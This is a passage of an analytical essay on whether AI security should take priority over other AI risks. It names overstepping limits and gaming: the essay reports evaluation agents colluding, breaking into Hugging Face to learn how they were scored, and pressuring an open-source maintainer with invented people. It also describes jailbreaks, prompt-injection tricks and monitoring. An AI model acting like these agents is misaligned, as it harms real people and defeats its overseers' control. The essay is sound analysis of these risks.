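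Nobody has reliable numbers for this comparison. Kolter told Shlegeris that there is no science of how much a given piece of research reduces the largest risks, and that people are relying on "vibes". This makes it hard to defend any strict ranking, including one that puts security first.

### Whether models fail under attack

Kolter's first step has strong support from AISI's tests, but attacks fool people too. Gray Swan ran a competition in which red-teamers could try to deceive a paid human worker or hijack an AI agent doing the same tasks in a web browser. Skilled attackers deceived the human workers 60% to 70% of the time. Some of the AI agents were easy to hijack, but attackers succeeded only a handful of times against a couple of them, and humans came fourth in the ranking.

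Some models now resist some attacks better than the people they might replace, which suggests that "unreliable under attack" is too crude a description. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, does not conclude that these agents are safer than people. They fall for different tricks, including some that would never fool a person, such as an email claiming that everything is a simulation and asking the reader to forward all future messages.

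Kolter thinks another difference matters more. Many organisations use the same few models, so one trick may work on all of them. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on each of 1,000 companies. If the outcomes are independent, it will succeed at about 100. If all the companies use one model, and the attack works either everywhere or nowhere, the average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that it succeeds at all 1,000. Insurers and governments should worry much more about the second case. That risk is a reason to give model security a high priority even where the average model is no easier to fool than the average employee.

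### Whether insecurity multiplies other risks

The second step is correct for harm that an attacker has to unlock. In simplified form,

*expected harm from misuse = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

If 1,000 people try to jailbreak a model, 1% succeed and each success does one unit of harm, the total is 10 units. If each success on the next model can do ten times as much harm, the total rises to 100 with the same safeguards. To keep it at 10, the developer has to cut the success rate to 0.1%.

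AISI's latest test suggests how quickly the last factor can grow. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with professional defences and without deliberately planting a route for an attacker. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A jailbreak that completely removed a model's safeguards would therefore give an attacker more today than in the summer.

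The test was easier for the models because nobody was watching the network for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

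The formula leaves out the help attackers can get from unprotected models. It also covers only misuse, so harm that arises without an attacker has to be added separately, and better resistance to jailbreaks may not affect that harm.

### What attackers have used

AI-assisted attacks are causing harm, but many do not seem to depend on jailbreaks. This weakens a simple argument for dealing with insecure models first, which is that they are already causing great harm.

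The clearest case involving a jailbreak is the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the hackers had got past the model's safeguards by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and presenting it as defensive testing. However, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, the model's output included invented usernames and passwords and described public information as extracted secrets. Google concluded at about the same time that existing AI attack tools were not very successful and were still being tested.

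A year later, on 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses and used automated hacking frameworks originally made for red-teaming. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to combining these frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

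TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report that a company contacted its hackers to give in to their demands, and the hackers asked it to wait until they had capacity.

Attackers don't need to jailbreak open models, and ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers retrain such models to suit their intelligence needs. Some attackers who buy resold access to a company's model may still need a jailbreak, though it is unknown how many do. The reseller gets around the company's checks on who its customers are, but the model's refusals and classifiers may still apply.

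The strength of Kolter's argument depends partly on what share of attacks use jailbreaks. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 70 use open models, 20 use resold access for requests that the model accepts anyway, and 10 use a jailbreak. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks would prevent at most 10 attacks, and fewer if some of those attackers switched to an open model. The NCSC mostly advises ordinary precautions, such as installing updates, limiting administrators' access and keeping backups, which work whatever the attacker uses.

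But these attacks are a biased sample. Criminals may be choosing open models partly because the safeguards on better models are hard to get past. If GPT-6.2 Astra had no safeguards, many of them would presumably use it. We would therefore expect jailbreaks to make up a low share of successful attacks whether safeguards were useless to study or working well. The low share weakens the claim that jailbreaks cause most of today's harm, but it does not show that developers could safely neglect them.

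Attackers' capabilities are also changing. In its annual report, the NCSC expects AI mainly to extend existing methods rather than find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Yet the same article describes urgent repairs after AI helped discover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites rely on. As finding new flaws becomes more important to attackers, jailbreaks that give them access to the most capable protected models will become more useful.

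### Failures without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or planted instructions for them to find.

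AISI found a similar problem in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

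Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are not good estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it within the rules. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

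These incidents provide the most direct objection to putting resistance to attack first, because a model that no outsider could manipulate might have done the same things. A developer that concentrated on jailbreaks would have missed the problem.

One reply is that these were security failures of another kind. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI sees the Hugging Face break-in as more a failure of control and monitoring than of alignment. AISI's remedies also support this view, since a security engineer would recommend the same measures for an untrusted employee. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

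The reply is persuasive about methods, but it changes the argument. Kolter's first step is about models that fail when someone attacks them, whereas here the model is the attacker. The usual distinction between safety and security, which Lin and colleagues base on whether anyone intended the harm, does not fit well either. No person intended the harm here, yet the agents searched for ways around obstacles much as a human intruder would. Defences that assume random errors would be too weak, as would filters that only look for malicious users.

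The incidents support Kolter's argument in one respect. The agents sometimes tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to read and carry out. A misbehaving agent can do more damage if the models around it are easy to hijack, so better resistance to prompt injection would limit that damage, though it would not stop the agent from misbehaving.

### Obedience to a harmful owner

Kolter's argument treats following the specification as the goal, but someone has to write the specification. A government could want a model that reliably identifies dissidents, and a company could want one that reliably deceives its customers. Write *q* for the chance that a model follows its specification, *O* for the harm it does when it obeys and *F* for the harm it does when it fails:

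*expected harm = q × O + (1 − q) × F*

Suppose a failure does 20 units of harm and obeying a well-meaning owner does 1. Raising *q*, the chance that the model obeys, from 90% to 99% then reduces the expected harm from 2.9 units to about 1.2. If obeying the owner does 50 units of harm instead, the same improvement raises the expected harm from 47 to 49.7. Greater reliability reduces harm only if obeying the owner does less harm than a failure.

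Unreliable models offer little protection against bad owners, however. An owner who controls the weights can keep retraining the model until it does what they want, and in the meantime its mistakes affect everyone else. Robustness can even restrain some powerful users. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with mass surveillance, a customer such as a police force would need a jailbreak to get round that rule. The developer itself can remove the rule, so restraining developers takes laws, outside inspection and people inside the company who are able to object.

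Security against theft raises the same difficulty. Keeping a model with its lawful owner helps only if the owner is more trustworthy than the thief. Brundage would presumably reply that governments can at least regulate an owner they can find.

Much of this concerns models that the public never uses. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, Shlegeris told Kolter that he worried more about systems running inside AI companies, since staff would be tempted to give them more freedom. Kolter thought that, in the very near future, powerful systems in wide public use were the greater concern. Seventeen months later, the agents that caused the July incidents were all running in tests, not in public products. AISI now warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

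### Work and power

Some effects of AI involve neither an attacker nor a malfunction. For example, translators can lose their jobs to a model that works as intended. Kolter does not treat such effects as security problems. A podcast summary from Carnegie Mellon University lists Kolter's four categories of concern as security threats, catastrophic misuse, uncontrollable superintelligence, and effects on jobs, the economy and mental health.

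Better security may bring these effects sooner. Kolter told Shlegeris that prompt injection was the single obstacle to the widespread adoption of agents, because no company wants an assistant that sometimes leaks its financial records. If developers remove that obstacle, companies will hand over more work to agents, and governments will have less time to prepare. This is a reason not to postpone the debate about employment until agents are secure, though it does not justify leaving them insecure.

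Security measures can also shift power directly. When a developer reserves its most capable models for organisations it has approved, those organisations gain an advantage over everyone else. The Fable 5 suspension showed that a government can cut off millions of users on security grounds within a day. Such measures may be justified, but who should get access is a political question that security specialists have no special authority to settle.

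### Competition for money and attention

Researchers, officials and journalists have limited time, so attention to security may leave them less time for other subjects. One security problem can also draw attention away from another. If politicians understand "AI security" mainly as stopping China from stealing American models, they may fund guarded data centres and overlook the security of the AI agents that hospitals and banks are installing.

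Kolter's remarks on incentives suggest that outside money is least needed for fixing prompt injection, because companies already have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Customers will not buy agents that leak their data. Companies have less reason to stop a paying user from harming strangers, because the strangers are not customers. Brundage thinks security is rewarded even less than safety, so companies may have less reason still to guard against theft by a foreign state. A government or charity would therefore add more by paying for defences against malicious users and thieves than for defences that companies need in order to sell their products.

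Loss of control may be a stronger candidate than any of them. Shlegeris points out that it is unusually hard to study, because models might sabotage the research, and developers might have to get it right the first time. Finding failures and fixing them works reasonably well against fraudsters, but in that case developers couldn't rely on it when it mattered most, so the work has to start early.

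More hopefully, security work may build skills and institutions that are also needed for other risks. AISI's incident is a small example. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and the institute had stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The team was using the kind of general monitoring that many organisations use to detect human intruders, and it caught an AI agent that no one had attacked or misused.

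General security skills helped AISI respond to the incident, but it would have needed specific work on how agents behave to anticipate the problem. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert did not come until the morning of 28 July. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself, because AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.
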